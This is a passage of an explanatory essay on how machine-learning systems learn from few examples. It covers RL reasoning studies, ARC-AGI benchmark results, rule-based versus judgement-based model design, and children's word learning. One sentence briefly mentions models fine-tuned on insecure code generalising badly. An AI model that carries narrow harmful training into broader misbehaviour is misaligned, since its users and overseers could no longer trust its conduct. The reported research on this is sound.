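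Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards handed out at random, and its score on the same 500 problems rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can only have strengthened habits that the model already had. They generally failed to help models from other families. Part of Qwen's success may also have come from having seen the problems before. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the model the first 60 per cent of each problem, it completed the rest word for word more than half the time, so it had evidently seen many of them in earlier training.

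Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the question more generally in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models try each problem many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a more than 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. So training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, but had apparently left them unable to solve a few others that the original models could.

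It is debatable whether one success in hundreds of attempts counts as a skill. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues knew that lucky guesses could count as successes, and found sound reasoning in some of the successful attempts. But a student who solved a problem once in 256 tries would not pass the exam, and if training then enabled him to pass, most teachers would say it had taught him something.

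Other experiments give direct evidence of new skills. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on many more kinds of problem. It then solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues themselves found that learning from a stronger model's solutions, as in s1, can add abilities that the original model lacked. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", suggests a middle position, in which training changes a few of the model's decisions.

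These findings are fairly consistent. Whether the model trains on one problem or a thousand, it already had most of the abilities that improve, and the examples change when it uses them. Longer training on varied problems can probably add more. With only a few hundred examples, it matters a great deal whether pretraining covered the subject. If it didn't, the results from LIMO's older model are a better guide than those from the newer one.

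### Puzzles with three examples

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019, test how well a person or a program can find a rule from a few examples. A typical puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones should not be enough.

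Current models can solve nearly all of the original version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model of that name solved 97.5 per cent of it. This is good evidence that learned systems can work with very few examples, but puzzles of the same kind had been public for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on a new version, warns that even carefully built fixed tests can lose their value as developers produce training data aimed at them.

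ARC-AGI-3 therefore replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July.

In September, the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The results differ because of the harness, the ordinary program that passes the screen to the model, stores what has happened so far and sends the model's moves to the game.

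| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every developer's model | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's record of the game | 99.9% |

The lower figure is the one to compare with other models, as the foundation does. The higher one measures what the model can do with software built around it. That software accounts for the 37-point difference, though it may work well only with a model as capable as Astra. Both results came out on the same day, so the difference does not reflect progress over time.

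Ordinary code had produced a similar result earlier. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, entered a trial version of the contest with a program that learned nothing from examples. It mapped the screens it had reached and the actions that connected them, and explored systematically. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, well ahead of agents built on the leading language models of the time.

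### "Find something to sit on"

Stark and Bowyer needed several pages of tests and number ranges to tell a program what a seat is. Today a person can show a general model a photograph of a room and type "find something to sit on". Hamdi's question about hot water for tea was this kind of instruction. If the model picks an upturned bin, the user can add "but not the bin", which changes the rule without new examples or training.

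In a sense this is a hand-written rule again, but it works because a learned system interprets it. The sentence contains no height or area, so the model relies on what it learned about "something to sit on" from the text and pictures it trained on. The definition of a seat, which was hard to write down, is now stored in parameters that nobody can read. A model can misperceive a scene even when the instruction is clear, as Waymo's question about the school bus showed.

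Developers now have to decide how much to tell a model in rules and how much to leave to its trained judgement. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic explains why it combines the two. It says that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose can lead to bad results. Anthropic therefore mostly explains its principles and relies on the model's judgement, but it absolutely prohibits a few actions where a mistake would be so serious that predictability matters more.

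Anthropic also worries about how a narrow rule generalises. If it trained a model always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional subject, even when doing so doesn't help the person, the model might learn that it should protect itself rather than care for people. Models fine-tuned on insecure code have generalised similarly from narrow training. These reasons explain Anthropic's choice but don't show that it works.

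Models do not always follow stated rules. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68 per cent of them. Newer models probably do better, and few people give 500 instructions at once, but small failure rates add up. If a model follows each of 50 rules 99 per cent of the time, and its lapses are independent, it follows all 50 only about 60 per cent of the time. A simple program could find every missing word in the report, so it makes sense to let ordinary code enforce rules that can be stated exactly.

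Some judgements can't be put into instructions, as Spangher and colleagues found with preferences that stated criteria missed. Examples are still the only way to show a model what somebody wants in those cases.

### What a child brings to a new word

A toddler who hears the word "chair" for the first time is in a similar position to the frozen network, although people often compare learned systems unfavourably with children, who can pick up the word from a handful of examples. By a second birthday, a child awake for 11 hours a day has spent about 8,000 hours looking at things. At only one glance a second, that makes 29 million views, nearly all without labels. Unlike a network trained on still pictures, children also handle objects, walk around them and choose where to look.

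Children also bring preferences to the task. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) showed young children an unfamiliar object with a made-up name. The children tended to apply the name to other things of the same shape, even when size or material differed. This inductive bias suits furniture well, and at least part of it seems to be learned. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) spent seven weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for groups of objects with the same shape. The children's vocabulary of object names outside the laboratory then grew faster than that of other children.

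In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (*Science*, 2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from one child's experience. The child had worn a head camera for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network trained on 61 hours of this video (about 1 per cent of the child's waking life over that time) and 37,500 transcribed remarks. It learned to give a picture and the words spoken at that moment similar representations, much as CLIP does. Given a word and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On photographs of objects against plain backgrounds, it was right only 34.7 per cent of the time.

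So a network with no built-in knowledge of words or objects can begin to connect the two from what one child saw and heard. This doesn't show that children learn this way. The network received written words, while a child must first find words in a stream of sound. It also learned much less than a two-year-old knows, though it had only a small fraction of a two-year-old's experience. Because this child might have been unusual, Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used over 500 hours of automatically transcribed video from three children. Networks of several designs learned to match words to objects from each child's recordings, although what they learned varied from child to child.

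Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had made a stronger claim for human learning in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (*Science*, 2015), although they tested adults. Participants saw one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find another example of it among 20 characters.

| | Errors |
|---|---|
| People | 4.5% |
| Lake and colleagues' program | 3.3% |
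| A neural network designed for such comparisons | 8.0% |
| A standard image network | 13.5% |

Their program treats a character as a set of instructions for drawing it. People programmed it to represent characters as strokes, which consist of smaller movements and join in certain ways. It learned from 30 other alphabets which strokes and joins are common. Given one new character, it searches for the instructions most likely to have produced it, then scores how well they would produce each of the 20 candidates. Like the network that Towell and Shavlik built from promoter rules, it combines a structure designed by people with numbers learned from examples.

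Three years later, the same researchers reviewed the replies in *The Omniglot Challenge* (2019). Networks had become much better at recognising a character from one example, though often with more alphabets to train on or an easier version of the task. They had improved much less at other things people can do after seeing one character, such as drawing new examples of it or inventing a character to fit the same alphabet. Both the people and the program drew on earlier learning. The adults, for instance, had been reading and writing for most of their lives.

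Nobody can control everything an infant looks at, so it is very hard to separate what evolution supplies from what a child has seen. Researchers can control what newly hatched chicks see. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, drew on experiments in which chicks grew up in chambers with a single object and later recognised it from new angles. The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what a chick moving around it would see, and trained a general-purpose image network on those pictures without labels. A simple classifier using the network's features could then also recognise the objects from new angles. The network's visual experience was matched to the chicks', so it did not seem to need more than they did, at least for this one task.
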